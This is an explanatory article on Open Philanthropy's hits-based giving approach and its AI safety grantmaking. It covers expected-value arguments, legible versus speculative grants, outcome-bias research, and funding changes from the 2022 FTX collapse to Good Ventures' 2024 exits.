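# Hits-based giving and easily justified grants in AI safety philanthropy since 2022

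## What did Open Philanthropy mean by hits-based giving?

In hits-based giving, a philanthropic funder backs projects most of which will fail, expecting a few very large successes to outweigh the failures. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the approach for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation Karnofsky then led. Open Philanthropy later became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe.

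Critics have since said that the organisation became less willing to make such bets and came to prefer grants that are easy to defend. They date the change to the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been another large donor to the field, and to a 2024 policy change by Open Philanthropy's main donor. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and by 2026 it was making much larger and faster grants. Both critics and defenders rely on parts of Karnofsky's 2016 essay.

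### The donor, the adviser and the first AI grants

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna. Together they founded a foundation, Good Ventures. After meeting them, Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they aimed to give away the majority of their net worth. Karnofsky was then running GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had started with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007, according to the biographical article *Holden Karnofsky*. GiveWell recommends charities to the public on evidence that anyone can check. In 2012 it opened a side project, GiveWell Labs, to look for other kinds of giving opportunities. The project grew into Open Philanthropy, a partnership with Good Ventures that became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

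Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, while Good Ventures supplies most of the money. The foundation has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. In its 2024 review, Open Philanthropy stressed that it is not a foundation and does not ultimately control what Tuna and Moskovitz do with their fortune. According to the same review, the whole approval process was at first an email to Tuna. In 2016 every recommendation still needed both her signature and Karnofsky's. The donors have been able to refuse grants since the organisation began, however much latitude they gave its staff.

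Open Philanthropy's work on AI began in March 2015, when it made risks from artificial intelligence a priority, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* lists an award of $1,186,000 that August to the institute, a nonprofit that was running a competition for research proposals with money from Elon Musk. Few other philanthropists were active in the field. Nobody could say with confidence which interventions would help. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that it was unclear even whether tighter regulation would do good or harm. Open Philanthropy saw a chance of 10% or more that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. It funded academic research, new institutions and specialist training, and gave wide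 freedom to its grantees, including some who disagreed with one another about what the danger was.

### The argument from expected value

Karnofsky starts from expected value, the average of a decision's possible results weighted by their probabilities. In Open Philanthropy's published example, a donor can spend $1 million on a grant that will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, or on one that has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths.

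- Certain grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented
- Risky grant: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented

Each grant costs $2,000 per death it is expected to prevent, and Karnofsky ranked them as equally promising. They differ only in outcome variance, or how widely the possible results spread around the expected one. The risky grant has a standard deviation of 1,500 deaths, three times its expected result, while the certain grant's is zero.

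A donor who goes only by expected value should be indifferent between the two grants in the example, and Karnofsky described his organisation as "unusually agnostic" about whether to take big risks or fund what is proven. The case for hits therefore depends on the empirical claim that, among the opportunities open to a philanthropist, long shots often have the higher expected value.

Making more risky grants reduces the chance that all of them fail, but slowly. A donor who makes ten independent grants of the second kind has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing no successes. It takes 22 such grants to reach a 90% chance of at least one success. Anyone who adopts the approach with a small budget, or judges it after a few grants, should expect mostly failures even if every decision was right.

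The essay's best-known number comes from Karnofsky's statement that Open Philanthropy was open to work more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. Eight months later, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) summarised this as a framework in which 90% of grants have zero impact. That summary turns a statement about the risk Open Philanthropy would accept into a forecast for its whole portfolio. Karnofsky came close to saying the same in a June 2017 talk, transcribed by GiveWell (2017), where he said that one might make ten grants and be "totally fine" if nine had no impact. However, the essay sets no target failure rate, so having few failures does not in itself mean that a funder has abandoned hits-based giving.

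### Why long shots might be worth more

Karnofsky supported the empirical claim in three ways, beginning with the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people now see as the start of the Green Revolution. By a common estimate, the Green Revolution saved over a billion people from starvation. According to one historian, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States funded long-term legal projects whose success they could not have predicted, and which Steve Teles credits with profoundly changing the legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, regardless of whether the effects were good. He argued that one such success could justify a portfolio that also contained many similar failures.

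The cases show that enormous successes happen, but not how often. Comparing hits-based giving with the alternative would require knowing how many failures there were for each success. Karnofsky raised this problem of survivorship bias in a footnote. He answered that the donors in his examples would have appeared on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists in their fields, so the number of forgotten failures must be limited. That argument does not provide a success rate. Wildeford proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. When an audience member at the 2017 talk asked which approach had the better record, Karnofsky said that he did not know and that nobody could find all the projects that had failed. He explained that Open Philanthropy had wanted to try hits-based giving partly to form a better opinion of it.

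He next argued from comparative advantage. Governments and investors have more money than even the largest philanthropists, but they must answer to voters or make a profit. A philanthropist can fund an unproven idea, wait decades for a result, and back something whose importance only a specialist would recognise. Other institutions tend to avoid such projects, so a donor who supports one provides money that nobody else would have.

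The remaining support was an analogy with venture capital, in which a few companies produce most of the returns. Karnofsky cited *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by the investor Paul Graham, and argued that hits-based giving suits philanthropists even better than investors because philanthropists don't need to make a profit. But it suits philanthropists less well in one respect, because investors eventually learn from a sale or a bankruptcy which bets paid off, while donors get no such measure. There may never be one for a grant meant to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

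### What a hits-based funder stops requiring

Much of the essay lists rules that Karnofsky considered sound in most settings but wrong for hits-based giving. He tested each rule by imagining the best possible grant, something on the scale of the Green Revolution, and asking whether the rule would have discouraged it.

A hits-based funder does not demand strong evidence before making a grant. Such evidence takes years and money to produce, so a funder that demands it will mostly find ideas that others have already explored and paid for. It is also hard to test in advance whether work aimed at influencing policy or science will succeed. A funder that drops the demand for strong evidence must also stop demanding a high probability of success, because it can rarely justify a high probability without such evidence. The funder still considers expert opinion but may side with a minority of experts,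 though Karnofsky added that it would be a bad sign if no experienced person agreed.

He also would not try hard to avoid controversy. In his view, many of the largest gains come from changing social norms or the opinions of people in power, which provokes opposition. His example is the pill, which was so controversial that governments and other funders stayed away. Their absence was part of what made McCormick's money so valuable.

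The rule most relevant to later disputes was that Open Philanthropy did not expect to be able to justify itself fully in writing, as Karnofsky put it. He feared that staff considering a grant would anticipate the public write-up and avoid the grant if the case looked too complex or rested on diffuse information. Subjects that are easy to explain to people with little background are likely to have broad appeal already, so a funder that selects for them will have trouble finding neglected ones. His example was the organisation's work on macroeconomic stabilisation policy, which he thought was important, and neglected because few people can follow it.

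Open Philanthropy's remedy was to separate deciding on a grant from explaining it publicly. A staff member recommended the grant in an internal document, and other staff rewrote the document for the public once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. The investigator could therefore look for the best grant without also worrying about how the write-up would read. Karnofsky still promised readers the main pros and cons, the most important premises, the process behind the grant, and some indication of how a sceptic could investigate further.

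Five months later, in September 2016, Karnofsky cut back the promise. He announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved philanthropic money had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only a broad outline. Full disclosure could also help a grantee's opponents, and the public's criticism was seldom useful because the public could not see the whole case. He thought GiveWell should still explain its reasoning almost completely, because it exists to persuade the public. For many of Open Philanthropy's grants since then, outsiders have known only the date, amount, recipient and general programme, and have had to guess at the reasoning.

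Karnofsky also chose not to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles, perhaps the position in the essay most open to criticism. He and many of his colleagues belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and he shared a house with friends from it. Barring friends from giving advice or seeking money would have excluded some of the people whose judgement he valued most. His safeguards were to tell decision-makers about these relationships, seek out the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. He granted that the danger of losing objectivity was still "greatly elevated" in these cases, but accepted it because, if a handful of grants produce most of the good, missing one of them is worse than making several poor ones.

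### Few decision-makers, and trust in the best informed

Karnofsky had given up evidence, consensus and public justification as filters, so he needed another way to tell good long shots from bad ones. He started with the criteria Open Philanthropy already used to choose causes, which were how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. He also argued that the person who knows a field best should largely determine the grants in it, because a compromise among many decision-makers would probably be reasonable and defensible but not extraordinary. Senior staff should question that person hard on doubtful points, without requiring an explanation of everything, and should question less as trust grows.

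Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, described how this worked in practice. Helen Toner managed the grantmaking process at the time. An investigator, usually the program officer for the field, first gathered the basics, including the possible downsides and whether someone else might pay. With a first sign-off the investigator could tell the applicant that Open Philanthropy was strongly interested, and a second sign-off from senior staff was necessary before the recommendation went ahead. An update of March 2017 added what the organisation called the 50/40/10 rule:

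| Share of a program officer's grantmaking | What senior staff must think of the grants |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | They understand the case and agree with it |
| Up to 40% | They are not persuaded, but could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more |
| Up to 10% | No agreement needed; some basic checks and a much shorter approval process |

In the 2017 talk, Karnofsky said of the last row that he might not understand why the officer thought a grant was good, but Open Philanthropy would make it anyway. The rule is a rare case of the organisation quantifying its tolerance for grants that its own leaders could not defend. That tolerance was modest, since half of each officer's grantmaking had to convince two people who, Karnofsky said, were not experts.

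Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning to its relations with grantees. Karnofsky preferred to give strong leaders money with few or no conditions on how they spent it, rather than pay unremarkable organisations to carry out plans that appealed to the funder. Toner went further, saying that if an applicant was impressive enough, Open Philanthropy did not want to worry much about whether the idea looked strong, and took it mainly as a sign that the applicant had a use for more money. Karnofsky also advised hesitating over anything that looked like a natural fit for another funder, because that funder either would soon pay for it anyway or had declined for good reason.

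Hits-based giving therefore depends heavily on choosing whom to trust. Karnofsky acknowledged this in the talk, warning that donors who try it without deep knowledge, either their own or a trusted adviser's, will end up with projects that merely look exciting.

### Limits on the approach

In the worked example, the worst outcome is that the grant achieves nothing. Many real grants also carry downside risk, the chance of doing harm. Suppose the risky grant had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, an 85% chance of no effect and the same 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 250, half that of the certain grant. Karnofsky told funders to consider how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and to proceed more cautiously and search longer for counter-arguments when the potential damage was greater. In the essay, he set no threshold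 at which possible harm should stop a grant.

Karnofsky also set limits to guard against arrogance, which he defined as holding overconfident views after too little investigation. He thought a hits-based funder would look arrogant to many people and ran a real risk of being so. He asked such a funder to state its doubts openly, to avoid implying that other people's causes are unimportant, and to understand the case against its ideas as well as the case for them. He was firmest about common-sense ethics, and ruled out deception and coercion however good the goal, because people convinced of unusual ideas had done great harm by deciding that the ends justified the means.

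Open Philanthropy's position on reputational risk was less settled. This is the chance that a grant damages the standing of the donor, the adviser or the field, whatever the project itself achieves. The essay accepts that hits-based giving can look bad. The September update is more protective of reputation. In it, Karnofsky warned that widespread misinterpretation of Open Philanthropy's thinking could make it less attractive as an employer, funder or partner, with serious consequences for its long-term impact. The checks on discretionary grants under the 50/40/10 rule were also meant to catch grants that created risks for Open Philanthropy. Even when it was most willing to take risks, the organisation considered its reputation worth some protection, but it published no rule for weighing reputation against a promising grant.

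### Legible grants

A legible grant is one whose merits an outsider with little background can readily see, for example from credentials, a track record or measurable output. One example is the $5.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2016 towards the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described it as the organisation's biggest grant to the field so far. Researchers from Cornell and the University of Michigan joined the centre's leader, Stuart Russell. He was a professor and a pioneer of AI, so a reader of that article needed no knowledge of AI safety to see why a funder might choose him.

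How easily a grant can be justified is separate from how widely its results could vary. Russell's credentials made the grant easy to defend, but nobody in 2016 could know whether the centre's research would make advanced AI safer, and the possible results ranged from nothing to a great deal. A hits-based funder has no reason to reject a grant for being easy to justify, but the essay warns against choosing one on that basis.

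The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was much harder to defend. It worked outside mainstream academia on a highly theoretical programme that few people were qualified to judge. Open Philanthropy asked technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent work, and one program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy described the total output as roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole problem.

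Open Philanthropy still recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, despite "strong reservations". Its reasons were the kind the essay describes. The assessment might be wrong, other funders were unlikely to step in, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also been early to describe the problem of giving an AI system the right values. But Open Philanthropy turned down a larger option of about $1.5 million a year for two years, and it counted part of the $500,000 as recognition of past contributions and compensation for the time MIRI had spent on the review. In 2017 it renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years.

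## How could anyone tell whether grantmaking has become less risky?

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI were hard to defend, and their results were uncertain. A funder that stopped making such grants would be taking less risk in some senses but perhaps not in others. Arguments about Open Philanthropy's caution tend not to distinguish between outcome variance, legibility, downside risk and reputational risk, although a change in one is often poor evidence of a change in another.

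### Variance, legibility, harm and reputation

These four invented grants show how the properties come apart.

| Invented grant | Outcome variance | Legible? | Downside risk | Reputational risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous laboratory tries a long-shot method for proving that an AI system is safe | High | Yes | Low | Low |
| An unknown person runs a routine introductory course on AI safety | Low | No | Low | Low |
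| A leading university group makes AI agents more capable in the hope of making them easier to control | High | Yes | High | Low |
| A competent researcher with a history of inflammatory remarks repeats a standard experiment | Low | Partly | Low | High |

A grant to the famous laboratory is easy to defend even though its project will probably fail. The course is harder to defend, because few outsiders could say why this particular teacher deserves the money, but it will almost certainly teach a few dozen people the basics and do little else. If a funder moved its money from unknown teachers to famous laboratories with long-shot projects, its grants would become easier to justify, but their outcomes would vary more.

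Downside risk overlaps with variance, because possible harm widens the spread of results. In the earlier example, the 5% chance of harm halved the risky grant's expected benefit and also raised its standard deviation from 1,500 deaths to about 1,920. A funder that declines the version that could do harm and keeps the harmless one lowers its variance and does more expected good, so even a committed hits-based funder should welcome this caution. Declining harmless long shots also lowers variance, but it reduces expected good whenever the long shots were worth more than their replacements.

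Reputational risk can be almost unrelated to a project's chances of success. A donor who refuses to fund the researcher in the last row avoids embarrassment, but the refusal is not evidence of how many failed projects the donor would tolerate.

The amount a funder publishes about its grants is also a poor guide to how much risk it takes. A foundation could make only easily defended grants, such as those to famous universities, and publish one line about each. Open Philanthropy did nearly the reverse in 2016, when it published a long and unflattering account of MIRI alongside its grant. If Karnofsky was right that staff shy away from grants that are hard to write up, publishing less could even make unusual grants easier to approve. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because publishing less also makes any shift toward safer grants harder to see.

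### Why results reveal so little

The obvious test of a portfolio's riskiness is how its grants turned out. Suppose two funders each make ten independent grants of equal cost. One makes cautious grants, each with a 90% chance of producing 1 unit of good. The other makes long-shot grants, each with a 10% chance of producing 10 units. Each funder's expected total is 10 × probability × payoff, and the standard deviation of that total is payoff × √(10 × probability × (1 − probability)).

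- Cautious portfolio: expected total 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9; standard deviation 1 × √0.9, or about 0.95
- Long-shot portfolio: expected total 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10; standard deviation 10 × √0.9, or about 9.5

The long-shot funder's portfolio is better on average, but its possible results are spread ten times as widely. It has a 35% chance of producing nothing, and if that happened, a reviewer who looked only at the totals would almost certainly conclude that the cautious funder had chosen better.

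A reviewer who could count successes could easily tell these two portfolios apart, since the cautious one should have about nine and the long-shot one about one. But this comparison is unusually easy. A third invented funder might make ten grants, each with a 90% chance of producing 1 unit, a 1% chance of producing 100 units and a 9% chance of producing nothing. The expected total is 19 and the standard deviation is about 31, more than three times that of the long-shot portfolio. Nearly all the variance comes from the chance of a large success, but there is a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) that none of the ten grants is one, and then the funder's record looks almost exactly like the cautious funder's.

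Detecting a change over time is harder still. If a funder moved from grants that succeed 10% of the time to grants that succeed 20% of the time, an analyst would need about 200 grants from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. This figure holds only if the analyst can recognise every success and the grants succeed or fail independently. Many AI safety grants depend on the same assumptions about how advanced AI will be built, so they are likely to succeed or fail together, and a few hundred of them may provide much less information than a few hundred independent grants would. Some of their results will also take many years to appear.

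A few years of results therefore cannot show how risky a portfolio was. Judging its risk requires looking at what the funder could see when it made each decision.

### What to look for at the time of the decision

Outsiders can use several features of grants as proxies for risk, though each can mislead.

| Proxy | Change that would suggest more caution | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Share of first-time grantees | The share falls | It also falls as a field ages and a funder renews grants that went well |
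| Individuals against institutions | More money goes to institutions | An institution may be pursuing a long shot, or passing the money on to individuals |
| Applicants' credentials | More applicants have prizes, senior posts or well-known employers | Credentials measure legibility, and people acquire them after a funder has backed them |
| Spread across research agendas | The funder backs fewer agendas | Concentrating on one uncertain agenda can raise the variance of the whole portfolio |
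| Grant size | Large grants replace small exploratory ones | A large grant may be the bolder bet, and successful grantees grow |
| Forecasts recorded at grant time | Staff assign higher chances of success | Staff can choose easy targets, and outsiders may never see the forecasts |
| Share of admitted failures | The share falls | It depends on the funder's candour and on how it defines failure |

Proxies based on grantees can mislead because grantees may become better established over time. An organisation that was new and obscure when a funder first backed it may be well known five years later, partly because of the grant. If the funder renews its support, the share of first-time grantees falls and average credentials improve, even if the funder would still back an equally promising but obscure newcomer. Comparing only first grants across periods removes part of this effect, but doesn't account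 for changes in who applies.

The spread of grants across agendas is also an ambiguous sign of risk, because a funder that backs many competing agendas might be more open to strange ideas but less exposed to chance across its whole portfolio. Suppose that the ten long-shot grants in the invented example all depended on one idea, so that they would all succeed or all fail. Their expected total would still be 10 units, but the standard deviation would rise from about 9.5 to 30.

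Forecasts come closest to measuring outcome variance directly, if they cover the results that matter. A grant may have a 90% chance of paying for three new researchers and a 2% chance of solving the problem they are working on. A forecast about hiring alone would make this grant look safe. Staff might also prefer such forecasts if their managers reward accuracy. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers at intelligence agencies could inflate their accuracy scores in this way, by taking on more questions that are easy to predict. A more useful record would state, before the grant is made, the chances of a very large success, of no effect and of harm.

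Admitted failures are the weakest of the seven measures, because Karnofsky's essay gives no target rate to compare them with. A grant with vague aims may never count as a failure, and a funder that stops discussing its mistakes will appear to make fewer of them.

All seven proxies also omit rejected applications if they are calculated only from the grants a funder made. A fall in grants to unknown individuals might mean that staff had become more cautious, that fewer such people had applied, or that the funder had less money. A funder with less money has to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. A higher bar rules out speculative grants that staff thought only marginally worthwhile, even if staff are no more averse to risk than before. The best test would compare the same funder's decisions on similar applications in different years, which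 requires a record of rejections as well as grants. Without that record, several proxies moving in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, though they could still share another cause, such as the field getting older.

### How fear of blame could favour legible grants

Staff may shift toward easily justified grants even if nobody tells them to. For example, a program officer might have to choose between a well-known laboratory and an unknown researcher whose project has a somewhat higher expected value. If the laboratory fails, colleagues will probably call it bad luck, but if the researcher fails, they may ask why anyone funded the project. The officer may choose the laboratory to avoid that blame.

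This explanation requires that people judge decisions by their results even when chance determined those results, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested for it in five experiments that gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In one, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. A preregistered replication with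 692 online participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), again found that outcomes affected ratings.

Another of the 1988 experiments is more relevant to long shots. A man in a story could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, a 14-point difference due to outcome bias. They rated the certain $200 at 9.3 when they knew the gamble would have paid off and 15.1 when they knew it would not. The cautious choice therefore scored higher than the gamble whatever happened, despite its lower expected value. Part of this advantage came from the appeal of certainty, since the advantage largely disappeared in a version where neither option was certain.

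The bias also affected whom participants trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a fellow student choose between decks of cards for them, with money at stake. Some read that this student had first drawn from a deck of unknown composition. When the student won, 13 participants became more willing to delegate and one became less willing; when the student lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Hits-based giving is vulnerable to this bias because Karnofsky wanted senior staff to question a program officer less as they came to trust that officer more. If that trust depends on luck, an officer whose first few long shots fail could lose discretion despite having chosen well.

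However, these participants were not judging grants, and Baron and Hershey gave them complete information, which donors rarely have. The two researchers accept that a bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Unlike a death in surgery, the failure of a research grant can go unnoticed, whereas a scandal involving a grantee attracts attention at once. Outcome bias among donors might therefore discourage grantmakers from taking reputational risks more than from funding long shots.

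Expecting to be judged can also affect effort. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2019) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Raising a project's chance of success from 5% to 10% adds as much expected good as raising it from 90% to 95%, but in the first case the project will probably still fail. A grantmaker with the same tendency would put too little work into improving long shots.

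Holding people to account does not always make them cautious. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to others. They found that it can either weaken or strengthen cognitive biases, as Hall (2015) notes. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only specialised forms of accountability make people more self-critical. People must expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Program officers seldom work under those conditions, because they usually have some idea of what the donor and senior colleagues think, and have earlier grants to defend.

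One remedy for outcome bias is to judge staff by their reasoning and methods, which researchers call process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that in laboratory experiments it made people less likely to persist with failing investments and improved their probability estimates. But in most of those experiments participants didn't know which methods the evaluators favoured, so they had to reason in a way that almost anyone could accept. In an organisation with well-known norms, staff can do what looks respectable instead. A grantmaking process that rewards strong references and a documented track record could therefore produce the preference for easily justified grants that it was meant to prevent. *Do the Right Thing*, a study that used a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, similarly found that accountability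 could lead managers to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, even at the expense of accuracy.

Accountability for results can also increase risk-taking. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people invested on behalf of others. Those who expected to explain the outcome more often made risky choices that were likely to make themselves money and lose their clients money.

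The most direct evidence on defensive choices comes from government. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. It defined a decision as defensive when a manager passes over the option they believe is best for the organisation and picks another to protect themselves. On average, managers reported that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions of the past year had a defensive component. About 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half were defensive in part. One manager, under pressure from superiors, had given a job to an internal candidate although an external applicant seemed better.

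Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated errors as something to learn from instead of looking for a culprit. The correlation was moderate, at −0.31, and the full statistical model, which included age, experience and job satisfaction, explained about 13% of the variation. The data came from a single survey, so they cannot establish that a culture of blame caused the defensive decisions. Managers may also have under-reported these decisions, and those with the most to hide may have declined to take part. Artinger and colleagues recommend rewarding the quality of the process over its outcome, but this faces the difficulty with known norms. Open Philanthropy's 50/40/10 rule instead let program officers make up to a tenth of their grants without persuading senior staff at all.

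A survey of civil servants cannot show how often foundation staff make defensive grants, because program officers do not answer to voters and Open Philanthropy told its staff to expect failures. A list of grants cannot show this either, because a grant to a famous laboratory is defensive only if the officer believed that another option was better. Outsiders can observe a move toward easily justified grants, but to learn whether fear of blame caused it, they would need candid testimony from staff or internal records of the options that staff rejected.

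Even a defensive grantmaker might not have a low-variance portfolio. Artinger and colleagues describe investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought assets they thought were overpriced because everyone else was buying them. This protected the investors from blame but exposed their firms to large losses. A program officer could similarly fund whichever AI safety agenda other funders favour, even if it is very unlikely to work.

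## What changed at Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2024?

By early 2023, Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar, when it no longer had enough money for all the projects it would once have supported in its long-term causes. In 2024, after Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work, Moskovitz publicly explained why he avoided certain grants, which donors seldom do. Either the higher bar or the withdrawal could have reduced the number of speculative grants, but they had different causes and affected very different amounts of money.

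### The collapse of FTX

FTX's philanthropy had quickly become a major source of money for longtermist organisations. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, so many of them work to reduce the risk of human extinction, including from AI. When the FTX exchange failed in November 2022, the leaders of its grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, resigned. They wrote in an open letter that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that funded them, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*.

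Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now had to consider FTX's former grantees alongside its own. Karnofsky warned that month that it would have to fund a lower percentage of the opportunities it saw. Its resources had also shrunk, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. He thought press estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth exaggerated the decline, since they left out money already in foundations, and Meta shares made up less of the portfolio than some people assumed. He still expected to spend billions of dollars on the same causes over the coming decades.

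Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out what it could afford. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the growth of the effective altruism community. Staff honoured existing commitments and kept making some grants, mostly urgent ones that seemed very likely to clear the eventual funding bar. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply, but promised no special treatment and warned that the bar would probably rise.

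Some readers urged Karnofsky to spend more instead for a year or so. They argued that extra money would go unusually far because FTX, a large funder, had just disappeared and its staff had already vetted these projects. Others replied that FTX's approval did not make a project good enough for Open Philanthropy.

### A higher funding bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year, and early in 2023 Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made over the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it over the other, based on rough estimates of impact and grantmakers' intuitions. For some large grants, they ranked the first million dollars separately from the next million, which would probably achieve less.

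Staff then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it used up its longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky said the choice between 20 and 50 years made no huge difference to the annual figure. For example, if the capital earned 5% a year above inflation, a 20-year plan would allow annual spending of about 8.0% of the initial sum, and a 50-year plan about 5.5%. Staff assumed longtermist work would receive 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's available money. Finally, they divided the ranked grants into tiers and chose a cut-off that would keep spending sustainable.

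| Value for money of a new grant | Decision under the new bar | Share of the past 18 months' longtermist spending |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | Fund it | About 40% |
| Tier 5 | Fund it under some conditions, such as a quick investigation | About 30% |
| Below tier 5 | Decline it | About 30% |

Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the recent spending would have met the new bar for funding. The bar had risen because more good projects were competing for less money, so he did not consider the other 45% bad. He expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or grow, since so many good projects now lacked a funder.

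Ideally, he would have estimated how much each dollar reduced the probability of an existential catastrophe, and funded every grant that did better than the least valuable one Open Philanthropy would ever otherwise make. He had seen several attempts at such estimates, but trusted none of their recommendations enough to follow them. The bar therefore depended mainly on the budget.

This method does not penalise long shots as such, though a higher bar removes marginal long shots along with marginal safe grants. The procedure may have slightly favoured legible grants, because staff could fund a tier-5 project more readily if it took little time to investigate, and a well-known institution usually takes less time to check than an unknown person. Staff may also have leaned towards the safer of two options when they imagined that they could make only one grant. No public evidence shows that either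 effect occurred.

Karnofsky published the shares but not the ranking. Readers asked for the full list, and people from several organisations offered to let him disclose their tiers. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether the grants below the bar were riskier than those above it.

### Karnofsky's departure

Karnofsky, who had helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, left the organisation in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to work on how to recognise and guard against dangerous AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* lists hits-based giving among his ideas that "remain central" to its grantmaking. Karnofsky thought the organisation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially because he was married to the president of Anthropic,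 a leading AI company.

Karnofsky's co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, now led the organisation alone and said that he worked more closely with Moskovitz and Tuna than before. Berger had previously overseen the work on global health, so one reader asked whether longtermist giving might decrease under his leadership. Moskovitz expected it to increase. He thought that he and his colleagues were spending too little on existential risk, because FTX's money was gone and he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. He added that he, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger had always decided together how much to give.

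### The exits of 2024

Later in 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said it had expanded into too many areas too quickly, because each new area required significant time and energy from its leaders. They wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt more committed to.

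Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision and said Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It said the exits did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities for impact. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise. He said staff would now need a stronger case to recommend any grant that might draw on the donors' limited attention, and he called the field's dependence on one funder a structural risk.

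Neither organisation published a list of the sub-causes. Commenters who knew some of the affected grantees named work on wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences that matter morally. Berger instead described digital minds as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, said some organisations connected with the rationalist community had also lost support. That community, centred on LessWrong, studies how to reason well, and many of its members work on AI safety.

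The exits affected much less money than the change of early 2023. Karnofsky had estimated that 45% of recent longtermist spending would fall below the new bar, while the exits cut less than 10% of the funding in any focus area. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, and the smaller one covers only work that Good Ventures was already supporting. It excludes grants that staff never proposed and projects that nobody started because a refusal seemed likely.

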